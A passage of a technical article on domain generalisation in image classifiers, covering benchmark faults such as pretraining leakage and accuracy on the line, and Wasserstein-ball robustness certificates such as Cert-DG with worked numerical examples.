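Some of this drop is because the poorly matched images are harder. Even a model that also trained on the test domain fell from 91.0% to 75.8% accuracy. But CLIPood's accuracy dropped by almost twice as much, so difficulty alone is unlikely to explain the whole drop.

For a model like CLIP, PACS mainly measures what the model learned in pretraining and how much of that it keeps after fine-tuning. CLIP scored 97.0% without training on any PACS images, while ERM fine-tuning on three of the styles lowered its accuracy on the fourth to an average of 85.2%.

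Someone who only wants a model that works may not mind this contamination, and Yu and colleagues agree that the strongest available pretraining is the right choice for that purpose. For a shop sorting product photos like the many already on the web, the contaminated score may be a good guide to how well the model will work. It is a poor guide for specialised images that rarely appear online. On Terra Incognita, the camera-trap dataset, CLIPood scored 58.5%, compared with 92.4% for the model that had also trained on the test location.

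### When does a new domain expose a shortcut?

Even a completely new domain may test the wrong kind of shift. *Rethinking GA2Ms* (2026) describes a common distinction between two kinds. In a diversity shift, the test inputs look different from anything in training, such as sketches when the training data were photos. In a correlation shift, a relation that held in the training data weakens or reverses. *OoD-Bench* (2022) compared methods on both kinds and found that methods with strengths on one kind had limitations on the other.

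Correlation shifts matter because models learn shortcuts, or spurious correlations, which are features that predict the label in the source data but not everywhere. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) gives an example from chest X-rays. Many images of collapsed lungs also show a chest tube, which doctors insert after the diagnosis. A model that relies on the tube can do well on such data but miss untreated patients, who most need a diagnosis. Testing it at a second hospital would not reveal the problem if most collapsed lungs there had tubes too.

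The earlier example with two measurements shows how the choice of test domain decides what a benchmark can detect. There the shortcut is $x_2$, whose link to $y$ has strength $\beta = 10$ in one source and $\beta = 20$ in the other. Compare a model that uses only $x_1$, the ERM model, and a third model that averages their predictions. Their expected squared errors are:

| Model | Sources | New domain, $\beta = 12$ | New domain, $\beta = 2$ |
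|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ only | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Average of the two | 0.39 | 0.46 | 1.02 |
| ERM | 0.18 | 0.15 | 1.30 |

The models keep their source-domain ranking on a held-out domain with $\beta = 12$, so relying on the shortcut appears to help. The ranking reverses if the held-out domain has $\beta = 2$. Both domains are new, but only the second shows that relying on the shortcut can hurt performance.

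Most image benchmarks behave like the domain with $\beta = 12$. When researchers test many models, those with higher accuracy on the sources usually have higher accuracy on the held-out domain as well, a pattern known as accuracy on the line. Write $A_P(f)$ and $A_Q(f)$ for the accuracy of a model $f$ on the source distribution and the held-out one. The pattern holds if there are a number $a > 0$ and a small $\epsilon$ such that, for every model,

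$$\big|\Phi^{-1}(A_P(f)) - a\,\Phi^{-1}(A_Q(f))\big| \le \epsilon$$

The function $\Phi^{-1}$, the inverse of the normal distribution function, stretches the scale near 0% and 100%. A negative $a$ would mean that models with higher accuracy on the sources do worse on the held-out domain.

Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* that accuracy on the line is a fault of the benchmarks, although many people have taken it as a sign that spurious correlations do little harm in practice. Their paper derives necessary and sufficient conditions for a shift to reveal that a model relies on spurious features, and proves that accuracy on the line disappears when these conditions hold. An earlier workshop paper by Salaudeen, Chiou and Koyejo, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation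 Learning*, puts the idea simply: the spurious correlation has to reverse in the test domain or become much weaker relative to the noise. In the example above, $\beta = 2$ makes it weaker and a negative $\beta$ would reverse it.

A benchmark that shows accuracy on the line therefore fails as a test of reliance on shortcuts. A benchmark that doesn't show it does not necessarily pass, since noisy labels can also break the pattern.

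### Which benchmarks pass?

Salaudeen and colleagues examined datasets from DomainBed and WILDS and found that most show accuracy on the line. *Spawrious* (2023) had already noted that DomainBed's datasets, except Colored MNIST, do not deliberately link labels to their surroundings. In Colored MNIST, the colour of a handwritten digit helps predict its label in the source domains but points to the wrong label in a held-out one. The dataset does not show accuracy on the line, but its coloured digits are very different from real photographs.

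Other datasets fall short in different ways. FMoW, a WILDS dataset of satellite images, has different label frequencies in African and non-African regions, but its test images differ from its training images mainly by being several years newer. Waterbirds and CelebA contain strong shortcuts, such as a background that predicts the type of bird, but have no unseen test domain. Salaudeen and colleagues suggest looking for events, such as a pandemic, that change real-world correlations.

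If unsuitable benchmarks are hiding the value of specialised methods, those methods should do much better on suitable ones. The evidence that they do is modest. *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021) added artificial shortcuts to medical data and reversed them in the test domain. With an extreme shortcut, ERM did worse than chance. Some specialised methods beat ERM but still did far worse than a model trained without the shortcut.

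*Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) tested ERM and invariant risk minimisation (IRM) on a version of Colored MNIST. IRM looks for features that have the same relation to the label in every source domain. With 500 training examples, IRM scored 72% and ERM 69%. With 2,000, IRM scored 91% and ERM 90%.

One can also fairly object to the word "misspecified", because a benchmark that is unsuitable for detecting shortcuts can still be a reasonable test of changes in style or location. And if accuracy on the line holds where people will use a model, improving its ordinary accuracy may be the right approach there.

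### Can an average hide a reversal?

A strong overall correlation could hide groups of images on which better models do worse. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, developed OODSelect to find such groups. They trained between 710 and 4,200 models per dataset, varying the network type, pretraining and settings. They recorded each model's accuracy on spare data from the sources and which held-out examples it classified correctly. An optimiser then searched the held-out examples for a subset of a given size that minimised the correlation between source accuracy and accuracy on the subset.

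The table lists the largest subsets they found with a correlation below −0.3:

| Held-out data | Examples | Largest subset | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays from another hospital system | 71,433 | 55,000 | 77% |
| Online comments, by demographic group | 52,823 | 25,000 | 47% |
| Tumour images, hospital 5 | 146,722 | 60,000 | 41% |
| VLCS, LabelMe photos | 2,656 | 800 | 30% |
| Tumour images, hospital 4 | 129,838 | 35,000 | 27% |
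| Terra Incognita, one camera location | 6,122 | 1,500 | 25% |
| PACS, sketches | 3,929 | 250 | 6% |

For the chest X-rays, the correlation was 0.86 on the full set and −0.60 on the subset. The signs can differ because a larger, opposite change in accuracy on the remaining images can outweigh the change on the subset. For example, if accuracy falls by one point on 77% of the images and rises by 7.7 points on the other 23%, overall accuracy rises by one point.

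The optimiser searches for negative correlations, so it is not surprising that it finds some. To check that they were not due to chance, Salaudeen and colleagues chose the subsets with one group of models and measured the correlations on another. The correlations stayed negative, though they were weaker when the two groups used different types of network. Random subsets kept the strong positive correlation. Subsets of the most often misclassified images had a correlation near zero, so hard or mislabelled images alone do not explain the effect.

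It is less clear what the selected images have in common. In Terra Incognita, they include partly hidden bobcats and infrared shots, while the images left out tend to show centred bobcats in daylight. In the chest X-rays, models that performed better overall did worse on patients with certain conditions of the lung lining or an enlarged central chest area. Most datasets lack the medical or demographic records needed for this kind of analysis, and descriptions by language models were unreliable.

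Picking the images farthest from the sources in CLIP's representation space did not work as a substitute for OODSelect in finding images on which better models do worse. The images picked this way often gave positive correlations.

### What are benchmarks still good for?

Benchmarks contain changes that no one had to think of in advance. A new hospital brings different scanners, staff and patients at once, and a new camera location brings different light and vegetation. Someone who defines an uncertainty set has to anticipate such changes or make the set large enough to include them.

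The faults described above also matter less when a model does badly. Leakage usually makes scores too high, so a low score despite leakage, such as CLIPood's 58.5% on Terra Incognita, is strong evidence of a weakness.

Shared benchmarks let researchers repeat a comparison and find its faults. Yu and colleagues could rerun ten methods under new rules because the datasets and code were public. Salaudeen and colleagues have also released their subsets.

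Newer datasets fix some of these faults. *NICO++* (2023) measured nine datasets and found that its own had the most covariate shift and the least concept shift, so the images change a lot between domains while the labels keep their meaning. Unlike PACS and VLCS, the dataset is also large enough for training from scratch. But it consists of real photos, so ImageNet pretraining still leaks into it, and it was not built to reverse shortcuts. Spawrious deliberately includes shortcuts in images generated by a text-to-image model, which gives researchers more control but makes the images less realistic.

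Dong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?*, extended standardised testing to models that combine several kinds of input, such as video and sound. Their benchmark, MMDG-Bench, has six datasets covering three tasks: recognising actions, diagnosing motor faults and judging speakers' sentiment. They compared ERM with eight specialised methods, training 7,402 networks and choosing models only by accuracy on source domains.

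Dong and colleagues conclude that specialised methods offer only marginal gains over ERM. The gain was marginal on the sentiment task, where the best method, MOOSA, scored 66.6% and ERM 65.6%, but larger on motors, where MOOSA scored 78.2% and ERM 69.9%. No method was best in every setting. MBCD had the highest average on kitchen videos with sound but the lowest of all nine methods on motors.

Adding a third kind of input did not always help either. On a dataset of actions by humans, animals and cartoon characters, ERM scored 68.9% with video and sound, and 67.9% when it also had optical flow, a record of how each part of the picture moves. All methods did considerably worse when the researchers corrupted or removed an input, which most earlier benchmarks in this area had not tested.

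Models trained on the test domain still did much better, reaching 99.9% on the motors. The average scores on the motors also hide a large difference between domains. MOOSA scored between 84% and 93% on three of the four operating conditions, but only 51% on the other.

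## How is the worst case over a Wasserstein ball computed?

A certificate needs no held-out domains. Mehra and colleagues built one for domain generalisation, called Cert-DG. Given a trained model, labelled source data and a radius, Cert-DG returns a value for the highest expected loss in the ball. It works with any training method because all it needs from training is the finished model.

Let $z = g(x)$ be the feature vector of an image $x$ in representation space, and let $Wz + b$ be the scores that the final layer gives the classes. Cert-DG measures distances between feature vectors, not between images, and allows no label to change. From here on, $P$ therefore stands for the source distribution over pairs $(z, y)$ of a feature vector and its label. The worst-case loss is

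$$L(\rho) = \sup_{Q:\,W_2(Q,P)\le\rho}\ \mathbb{E}_{(z,y)\sim Q}\,[\ell(Wz+b,\,y)]$$

Searching the ball directly for the worst case is infeasible, because the ball contains infinitely many distributions, and their mass can be spread over the whole space in any way.

### Reducing the problem to one number

A result from optimisation theory, strong duality, replaces the search over distributions with a separate search for each data point and a search for a single number $\gamma$:

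$$L(\rho) = \min_{\gamma\ge 0}\Big\{\gamma\rho^2 + \mathbb{E}_{(z_0,y_0)\sim P}\,[\phi_\gamma(z_0,y_0)]\Big\}$$

$$\phi_\gamma(z_0,y_0) = \sup_{z}\,\big\{\ell(Wz+b,\,y_0) - \gamma\|z-z_0\|^2\big\}$$

The multiplier $\gamma$ is the penalty per unit of squared distance for moving a point. The surrogate loss $\phi_\gamma$ is the highest value of the loss minus this penalty that one point can reach by moving. A large $\gamma$ keeps the best move short, but with a small $\gamma$ the maximum can be at a distant point where the model does badly.

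The right-hand side is an upper bound for every value of $\gamma$, though a poor choice makes it loose. For any distribution in the ball, some plan moves the source data onto it with an average squared distance of at most $\rho^2$. By the definition of $\phi_\gamma$, a point that moves from $z_0$ to $z$ has a loss of at most $\phi_\gamma(z_0,y_0) + \gamma\|z-z_0\|^2$. Averaging over all points shows that the expected loss is at most $\gamma\rho^2$ plus the average surrogate loss.

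The remaining step is to show that some $\gamma$ gives exactly $L(\rho)$. Zhang, Yang and Gao (2022), in *A Simple and General Duality Proof for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, do this by treating the worst-case loss as a function of the budget, which here is $\rho^2$. Suppose one distribution has a transport cost of 1 and a loss of 0.4, and another has a transport cost of 3 and a loss of 0.6. An equal mixture of the two has a transport cost of at most 2 and a loss of 0.5. Any two distributions can be mixed this way, so the graph of worst-case loss against budget is concave, meaning it can flatten but never steepen as the budget grows.

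At any point on a concave curve, we can draw a straight line, with slope $\gamma$, that touches the curve there and lies on or above it everywhere else. The line's height at zero budget is the largest possible value of the average loss minus $\gamma$ times the average transport cost, with no limit on distance. Without a shared limit, we can choose the best move for each point separately, so this height is the average of $\phi_\gamma$. At a budget of $\rho^2$, the line is higher by $\gamma\rho^2$, which gives the formula.

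Earlier proofs used more advanced mathematics or needed extra conditions, such as a bounded loss or a continuous cost. The newer proof allows any loss and any moving cost, as long as a technical condition lets us maximise point by point. However, the formula can fail at $\rho = 0$. If a model is right at the only data point and wrong everywhere else, its worst-case error is 0% at radius zero and 100% at any positive radius.

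### How Cert-DG searches for the worst case

Cert-DG alternates between moving the points and adjusting the price:

1. Compute the features of the source images and make a movable copy of each feature vector.
2. Take a batch of copies and move each one a small step in the direction that most increases its loss minus the charge for distance.
3. Compare the batch's average squared distance from the originals with $\rho^2$. Lower $\gamma$ if the copies have moved less than the budget allows, and raise it if they have moved more.
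4. Keep $\gamma$ within preset limits, save the new positions and go on to the next batch.
5. After a set number of passes through the data, return $\gamma\rho^2$ plus the average of loss minus charge.

Computing the worst case for 1,000 points takes about a minute on a computer with a graphics processor. It is fast because the network's weights stay fixed and each point's search involves only the final layer.

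Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017) introduced the idea of fixing a penalty $\gamma$ and maximising point by point, in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*. They chose $\gamma$ in advance and accepted whatever radius resulted, whereas Cert-DG takes the radius as given and searches for $\gamma$. They also moved the inputs themselves, so their search has a guarantee only if the network is smooth. For networks with ReLU units, the most common kind, they proved that finding the worst input is NP-hard, so no known method does it efficiently in every case. Moving the features avoids this difficulty, because only a linear layer separates them from the scores.

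### The error rate as a budget

The worst case has a simpler form with the 0-or-1 loss. Moving a point raises the loss only if the point becomes misclassified, so each point either stays put or moves to the nearest place where the model gets it wrong. If $d_i$ is the distance from point $i$ to that place, the surrogate loss is $\max\{0,\,1-\gamma d_i^2\}$. For points the model already gets wrong, $d_i$ is 0.

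*Adversarial Classification via Distributional Robustness with Wasserstein Ambiguity* (Ho-Nguyen and Wright, 2020) shows that the dual is then the problem of moving data points so that as many as possible are misclassified, while the transport cost averaged over all the data stays at or below $\rho^2$. The best strategy is to start with the points that can be misclassified at the lowest transport cost.

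For example, suppose five points have squared distances to misclassification of 0, 1, 2, 4 and 8, and let $\rho^2$ be 0.6. The model already gets one point wrong, so the source error is 20%. The squared distances moved can average at most 0.6 over the five points, so they can total at most 3. That is exactly enough to misclassify the points at squared distances 1 and 2. Three of the five points are now wrong, so the certified error is 60%.

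The dual gives the same answer. At $\gamma = 1/2$, the surrogate losses are 1, 0.5, 0, 0 and 0, which average 0.3. Adding $\gamma\rho^2 = 0.3$ gives 0.6, or 60%. Other values of $\gamma$ give valid but sometimes looser bounds, such as 80% at $\gamma = 1$ and 76% at $\gamma = 0.1$.

If the remaining budget is too small to move all of a point's mass, the worst-case distribution moves only part of it. With $\rho^2 = 1$, the total budget is 5. Moving the first two points leaves 2, which is enough to move half the mass of the point that requires 4. The certified error is then 70%.

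The shared budget also explains why this worst case can be much worse than that of an ordinary adversarial attack, which lets every point move up to the same distance. If no point in the example could move by a squared distance of more than 0.6, every correct point would stay correct and the error would stay at 20%. In the Wasserstein ball, the points that must move squared distances of 4 and 8 to become wrong can stay where they are, which leaves their share of the budget for points that need to move less.

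At small radii, the certified error therefore depends entirely on the least secure points. Ho-Nguyen and Wright prove more generally that the certified error is at most $p$ as long as $\rho^2$ is no more than $p$ times the average cost of the lowest-cost fraction $p$ of the points. In the example, the lowest-cost 60% of points have an average cost of 1, so the certified error is at most 60% up to $\rho^2 = 0.6$. Changing the highest-cost point's cost from 8 to 800 would not affect this bound.

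### Why distances need a common unit

A radius of 2 in one model's representation space can't be compared with a radius of 2 in another's. If we multiply all of a network's features by 10 and divide the weights of its final layer by 10, the network outputs the same scores, but every distance between features becomes ten times as large. Different training methods, and even different random starting weights, lead to different feature scales.

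This is why Mehra and colleagues use normalised distance, whose unit, $\rho_{\text{adv}}$, is the distance from the sources to their nearest fully misclassified version. Since no plan can misclassify a point more cheaply than by moving it to its nearest misclassified position,

$$\rho_{\text{adv}}^2 = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} d_i^2$$

For the five points, this is $15/5 = 3$, so one unit is about 1.73. The radius with $\rho^2 = 0.6$ therefore has a normalised distance of 0.45.

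Dividing by $\rho_{\text{adv}}$ removes the arbitrary scale, but $\rho_{\text{adv}}$ is a root mean square, so the most secure points dominate it. If the largest transport cost were 800 instead of 8, $\rho_{\text{adv}}$ would grow to 12.7. The certified error would still be 60% at the same raw radius, but that radius would correspond to a normalised distance of only 0.06. On a plot of certified error against normalised distance, the model would look much worse, although the only change is that one point has become safer.

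### Why certified error always reaches 100% at distance 1

At a normalised radius of 1, the certified error is 100% for every model, however good, because of how the unit is defined. A ball of that radius is just large enough to contain the distribution in which every point has moved to its nearest misclassified position, and the model gets every point in that distribution wrong.

We can also work out a minimum for smaller radii. Let $e$ be the source error and $r$ the normalised distance. Mix the fully misclassified distribution, with weight $r^2$, and the original source distribution, with weight $1-r^2$. Only a share $r^2$ of the mass moves, so the cost is $r^2\rho_{\text{adv}}^2$, exactly the budget at distance $r$. The mixture's error is $r^2 + (1-r^2)e$, and the worst case can't be lower than that:

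$$\text{certified error at } r \;\ge\; e + (1-e)\,r^2$$

Buying the cheapest points first usually does more damage than this mixture, as the five points show:

| $\rho^2$ | Normalised distance | Certified error | Minimum from the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 20% | 20% |
| 0.2 | 0.26 | 40% | 25% |
| 0.6 | 0.45 | 60% | 36% |
| 1.4 | 0.68 | 80% | 57% |
| 3 | 1 | 100% | 100% |

The two columns would be equal at every distance if all correctly classified points were equally far from misclassification.

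For a model with a source error of 5%, the certified error at a normalised distance of 0.5 is at least 29%. Its error can be certified at 10% or less only up to a distance of 0.23. For a model with no source error, that limit is 0.32.

So a better training method can't lower the certified error at distance 1, but it can make the unit larger relative to the distance to the domains that matter, which reduces their normalised distance. Comparing two models at the same normalised distance can mislead, because each model has its own ball and the two may contain different domains.

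Cross-entropy, the loss that most classifiers minimise in training, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct class. It has no maximum, so its certified value can keep rising beyond distance 1. When the model answers wrongly, the probability it gives to the correct class is at most one half, so the loss is at least $\ln 2$, or about 0.69. Dividing a certified cross-entropy loss by 0.69 therefore gives an upper bound on the error rate, but this bound is below 100% only if the certified loss is below 0.69.

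Cross-entropy can also rank a model that makes more errors above one that makes fewer. Suppose there are ten classes. A model that always scores the correct class slightly above the other nine, which are tied, makes no errors but has a loss of about 2.30. A model that always ranks the correct class just behind one other, and gives the remaining eight almost no probability, is always wrong but has a loss of about 0.69. Le, Dao and colleagues (2025), in *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error*, prove that such reversals can happen at every positive radius. They also found pairs of trained image classifiers that were ranked one way by estimated worst-case error and the other way by estimated worst-case cross-entropy. These reversals are a reason to certify the error rate directly when it is the quantity of interest.

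### Why not measure distance between images?

A guarantee in terms of images would be easier to interpret, since everyone can look at the same pixels, but real changes of domain are often very large when measured in pixels. In an example from Mehra and colleagues, models trained with Wasserstein matching on Rotated MNIST, a digits dataset, at rotations from 0° to 60° classified about 95% of digits correctly at 75°. Yet the normalised distance between the 75° images and the source images was about 5.

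The certified error is already 100% at a distance of 1, so a certificate at 5 is vacuous, even though the model performs well on the new domain. The distance to the new domain is probably large because the unit is small. Tiny changes to carefully chosen pixels can make an ordinary network misclassify a digit, while rotating the digit changes many pixels by a lot.

A network that has learned to ignore rotation can place a rotated digit close to the upright one in representation space. Many domain generalisation methods train the features to bring the source domains together, and Mehra and colleagues find that unseen domains generally end up closer too. They certify at the last layer before the scores because the computational difficulties would return at earlier layers, and training would have less opportunity to bring the domains together there.

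Even in representation space, the PACS domains on which G2DM did fairly well lay at a normalised distance of about 1.2, and at that distance the certified error is again 100%.

The guarantee also becomes harder to interpret. Distances in representation space depend on the network, so retraining it changes which domains lie inside a ball of a given radius.

### Does the search find the true worst case?

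A certificate has to be an upper bound on the worst-case loss. The dual formula gives one for every $\gamma$, although a poor choice of $\gamma$ makes it loose, as long as the surrogate loss used for each point is at least its true maximum. If the search over a point's possible positions stops at a lower value, the average surrogate loss is too small, and the result may be below the true worst case.

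When Cert-DG's search settles, the copies' average squared distance from the originals should equal $\rho^2$. The distance penalty and the term $\gamma\rho^2$ then cancel, so Cert-DG returns the copies' average loss. The copies form one distribution inside the ball, so their loss can equal the worst case but can't exceed it. The result is therefore a correct certificate only if every point has reached its true maximum.

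Gradient ascent can miss that maximum. Mehra and colleagues also certify models with a modified hinge loss, which depends on $t$, the correct class's score minus the highest score among the other classes. The loss is $1-t$ when $t$ is below 1, and $-0.1(t-1)$ when $t$ is above 1. They added the slight slope above 1 because the ordinary hinge loss is flat there and gradient ascent would not move.

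The hinge loss has a kink at $t = 1$, which can give the search two peaks, and gradient ascent may climb the lower one. Suppose there is one feature, equal to $t$, and a point starts at $t = 4$ with $\gamma = 0.05$. Gradient ascent stops at $t = 3$, where the loss minus the penalty for moving the point is −0.25, but the true maximum is 2, at $t = -6$. Mehra and colleagues describe the search for the hinge loss as strongly concave, which would mean that it has a single peak.

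This loss consists of linear pieces, and for each piece a short formula gives the maximum of loss minus charge. The largest of these values is the exact surrogate loss, so no search is necessary.

For cross-entropy, the search has a single peak if $\gamma$ is large enough. With two classes whose weight vectors differ by $w$, any $\gamma$ above $\|w\|^2/8$ is enough. The slope that remains when the search stops then limits how far the value found can be from the maximum, and adding this limit to the value gives a true upper bound. At larger radii, the best $\gamma$ is smaller and may fall below the threshold. A user can still keep $\gamma$ above the threshold and accept a looser bound.

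For the error rate, Mehra and colleagues look for each point's nearest misclassified position with the Carlini–Wagner attack, an iterative search for a small change that makes a model wrong. On models trained with existing methods, the attack succeeded for more than 95% of points and took about two minutes for 1,000 points. A successful attack may still find a misclassified position farther away than the nearest one, which makes the point look more secure than it is and the certified error too low.

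Since the final layer is linear, we can calculate the distance exactly. Ho-Nguyen and Wright give the formula for two classes. With more classes, each rival $k$ beats the correct class $y$ on one side of a flat boundary, and the nearest of these boundaries decides the distance:

$$d = \min_{k\ne y}\ \frac{\max\{0,\,(w_y-w_k)\cdot z + b_y-b_k\}}{\|w_y-w_k\|}$$

Here $w_k$ and $b_k$ are the weights and offset for class $k$ in the final layer. PACS has seven classes, so this takes six short calculations per image. With these distances, allocating the budget greedily gives the exact worst-case error for the sample.

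No such formula exists for whole deep networks, and attacks on image classifiers show how much a search can miss. Le and colleagues tested a classifier with 84.6% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of small photos in ten classes. They used a Wasserstein ball in which the distance between two images is the largest change to any pixel value. An existing attack lowered accuracy to 46.7%. When they added more candidate images and let the attack divide its budget among them to lower accuracy as much as possible, accuracy fell to 31.4% at the same radius. A better search for nearby misclassified images lowered it to 25.2%. Treating 46.7% as a certified accuracy would therefore have overstated worst-case accuracy by at least 21 points.

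*Concave Certificates* (Chu, 2026) bounds the worst case from below and above, because computing it exactly is intractable in general. For the five points with $\rho^2 = 0.6$, the lower bound gives each point its own budget of 0.6. This is enough to move 60%, 30%, 15% and 7.5% of the mass of the four correct points, respectively, which makes the error 42.5%. The upper bound treats every point as if it were as easy to move as the easiest correct one, which adds 60 percentage points to the source error and brings it to 80%. The true value is 60%. The upper bound is loose, but it guarantees a limit on the error, which an attack can't do.

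### Does a bound for the sample hold for the population?

Cert-DG centres its Wasserstein ball on the available source images, not on the full distribution that produced them. Another sample from the same sources would give a different worst case, so the computed one may be too favourable.

Mehra and colleagues reply by citing a theorem of Sinha and colleagues. With high probability, the worst-case loss around the true source distribution is at most the value of the dual for the sample plus an error term proportional to $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of examples. The theorem requires a bounded loss, but cross-entropy is unbounded when features can be arbitrarily large. The error term also accounts for every model that training might have chosen, so it grows with the size of the network. Sinha and colleagues warn that the bounds may be too large for security-critical uses, and they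 omit the error term when plotting their certificates.

For the error rate, there is a cheaper solution if the model is already fixed and the sample consists of fresh source images. The surrogate loss then lies between 0 and 1, and a standard result on averages (Hoeffding's inequality) applies. For a $\gamma$ chosen in advance, the following holds with probability at least $1-\delta$:

$$L(\rho) \le \gamma\rho^2 + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max\{0,\,1-\gamma d_i^2\} + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

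With 1,000 images and 95% confidence, the last term adds 3.9 percentage points. Trying 100 values of $\gamma$ and keeping the best raises this to 6.2 points. The images must be independent draws from the source domains, and the model must not have been trained on them, since training tends to move training examples away from the boundary.

*Distributionally Robust Logistic Regression* (2015) chooses the radius to account for sampling error. If the ball around the sample is large enough, the worst-case error over the ball is at least the true error with a chosen probability. But this guarantee covers only the source population. Covering new domains as well requires adding their distance from that population to the radius.

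### What if the worst features match no image?

The copies in Cert-DG can move anywhere in representation space, including to positions that the network would never compute from any image. The certified loss is still an upper bound for any real domain whose feature distribution lies inside the ball, but allowing these impossible positions makes it higher than it needs to be.

Mehra and colleagues acknowledged the problem and tested how much it matters. They repeated the calculation on Rotated MNIST for models trained with Wasserstein matching and with G2DM, but this time they changed the images and passed them through the network, so that all the features came from some image. They still measured distance in representation space. The certified losses from the two calculations were very similar, and closer still for models trained to have a low worst-case loss.

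The search through the whole network is the harder of the two and may have missed worse images. Missing them would have widened the gap between the two results, so the small gap is encouraging if the search in representation space came close to its true maximum. But the test used a simple dataset, Rotated MNIST, and the altered images could be any arrangement of pixels, including ones no camera or pen would produce. The worst case over realistic images may be much lower.

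### What happens when class proportions change?

Because changing a label has infinite transport cost, no finite radius covers a domain with different class proportions. If the source has 50% dogs, a domain with 51% dogs falls outside the ball, even if every new picture looks just like a source picture.

Sinha and colleagues use the same kind of cost, explaining that in supervised learning the interest is often in changes to the features and not to the labels. This is reasonable when someone is tampering with images, but it makes the distance between two domains infinite unless their class proportions match exactly, which is rare in real data. Getting a finite distance requires either balancing the classes first or giving label changes a finite cost. Wasserstein matching does the latter in training, but Cert-DG's guarantee does not apply to a distance calculated that way.

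One way around this is to certify each class separately. Let $\pi_k$ be the share of class $k$ in the new domain, and let $C_k(\rho_k)$ be the certified loss for that class at a radius $\rho_k$. If the new images of every class lie within their radius of the source images of the same class, the loss in the new domain is at most

$$\sum_k \pi_k\, C_k(\rho_k)$$

For example, if the certified error is 10% for dogs and 40% for guitars, the bound is 25% for a domain with equal numbers of both and 37% for one where 90% of the images show guitars. If the new proportions are unknown, the highest certified error of any class, here 40%, is still a valid bound.

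## What did certification show about existing methods?

Mehra and colleagues applied Cert-DG to models trained with four methods. WM and G2DM are designed to make the sources look alike in representation space. CDAN works like G2DM, but the networks it trains to tell the sources apart also use the class labels. VREX penalises differences in loss between the sources.

The researchers trained each model on two arbitrarily chosen domains: rotations of 0° and 15° in Rotated MNIST, cartoons and sketches in PACS, and Caltech-101 and SUN09 in VLCS. For PACS and VLCS, they fine-tuned a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet and reduced its features to 128 dimensions, because estimating a Wasserstein distance takes more data in higher dimensions.

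They then plotted each model's certified loss against normalised distance, along with its actual loss on corrupted test images. For WM on Rotated MNIST, they also plotted the loss under two attacks, one on the images and one on the feature vectors. The certified loss was far above the losses on corrupted and attacked data, even close to the sources. Results were similar for the modified hinge loss and cross-entropy. WM had lower certified losses than the other three methods.

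The next table gives their results for WM and G2DM on four unseen domains. The losses are cross-entropy, and each certificate's radius is the distance from the source domains to the unseen domain in the model's own representation space.

| Unseen domain | Method | Accuracy (%) | Actual loss | Certified loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30° rotation | WM | 92.11 | 0.26 | 1.87 |
| | G2DM | 93.86 | 0.24 | 4.54 |
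| 45° rotation | WM | 65.59 | 1.21 | 3.76 |
| | G2DM | 70.58 | 1.25 | 7.21 |
| Art | WM | 73.24 | 0.82 | 2.63 |
| | G2DM | 75.68 | 1.16 | 11.57 |
| Photo | WM | 91.55 | 0.35 | 2.14 |
| | G2DM | 89.64 | 0.45 | 11.23 |

On 30° rotations, G2DM is slightly more accurate than WM but has more than twice the certified loss. On paintings, its certified loss is ten times its actual loss.

Only one of the eight certified losses in the table, WM's on 30° rotations, is lower than that of a model that ignores the image and gives every class the same probability. Such a model has a cross-entropy of $\ln 10 \approx 2.30$ on digits and $\ln 7 \approx 1.95$ on PACS, whatever the distribution, so that is also its certified loss at every radius. All eight certified losses are vacuous as bounds on the error rate, because a certified cross-entropy loss has to be below 0.69 to rule out an error rate of 100%.

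### What does the gap mean?

Mehra and colleagues take the gap between certified and actual loss as evidence that benchmarks miss harmful distributions. A workshop version of the paper, *Do Domain Generalization Methods Generalize Well?* (2022), goes further and concludes that existing methods' high worst-case losses near the sources "show their lack of generalization to unseen domains".

If the search works, the harmful distributions exist in representation space. But they exist for every classifier, because the certified error always reaches 100% at a normalised distance of 1, and at any shorter distance it can't fall below a minimum that is higher than the source error. So their existence alone can't show that a method generalises badly, and it matters only if real domains resemble them.

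The gap may instead arise because the ball contains distributions that no real domain resembles. Suppose a model separates two equally common classes by one feature, with one class at −1, the other at 1 and the boundary at 0. A new camera that shifts every example to the right by 0.7 causes no errors. The worst-case distribution at the same distance moves about half of the examples across the boundary, each towards the opposite class, which raises the error to about 50%. A new camera is unlikely to do this, because it would have to shift images in different directions depending on their labels.

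The PACS results partly support this reading, because G2DM classified most paintings and photos correctly at a distance where the certified error is already 100%. However, two domains are too few to show that all real domains are this harmless.

Some real changes move classes towards each other. In the chest X-ray example, a hospital might scan patients with collapsed lungs before they get a chest tube, and scan other patients who have tubes for different reasons. To a model that relies on the tube, patients with collapsed lungs would then look healthier, and some patients without them would look sick. The worst case over a Wasserstein ball may be a reasonable warning about a reversed shortcut like this, even if it is far too pessimistic about a new camera.

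The ball can also leave out ordinary domains. Kim, Jo and colleagues (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Classification for Multi-Source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, argue that small balls around the source suit minor shifts but not structured ones. If 90% of the source images show daytime scenes and 10% show night, a domain with the proportions reversed contains no new kinds of scene, but it can lie far from the source because most of the source's mass has to move from day to night to match it. Their method instead puts the ball around unlabelled images from the target domain, so that domain is no longer unseen.

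Researchers who train on worst-case distributions often restrict them for similar reasons. *Cross Contrasting Feature Perturbation for Domain Generalization* (2023) aims for distributions far from the source, with a penalty for losing the meaning of each image. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Extending Rademacher Complexity-Based Generalization Theory to Domain Generalization*, consider only domains whose density is not too concentrated relative to the average of all domains. This excludes distributions that put features where no domain has any. But the average includes unseen domains, so researchers can't check the condition using source data alone.

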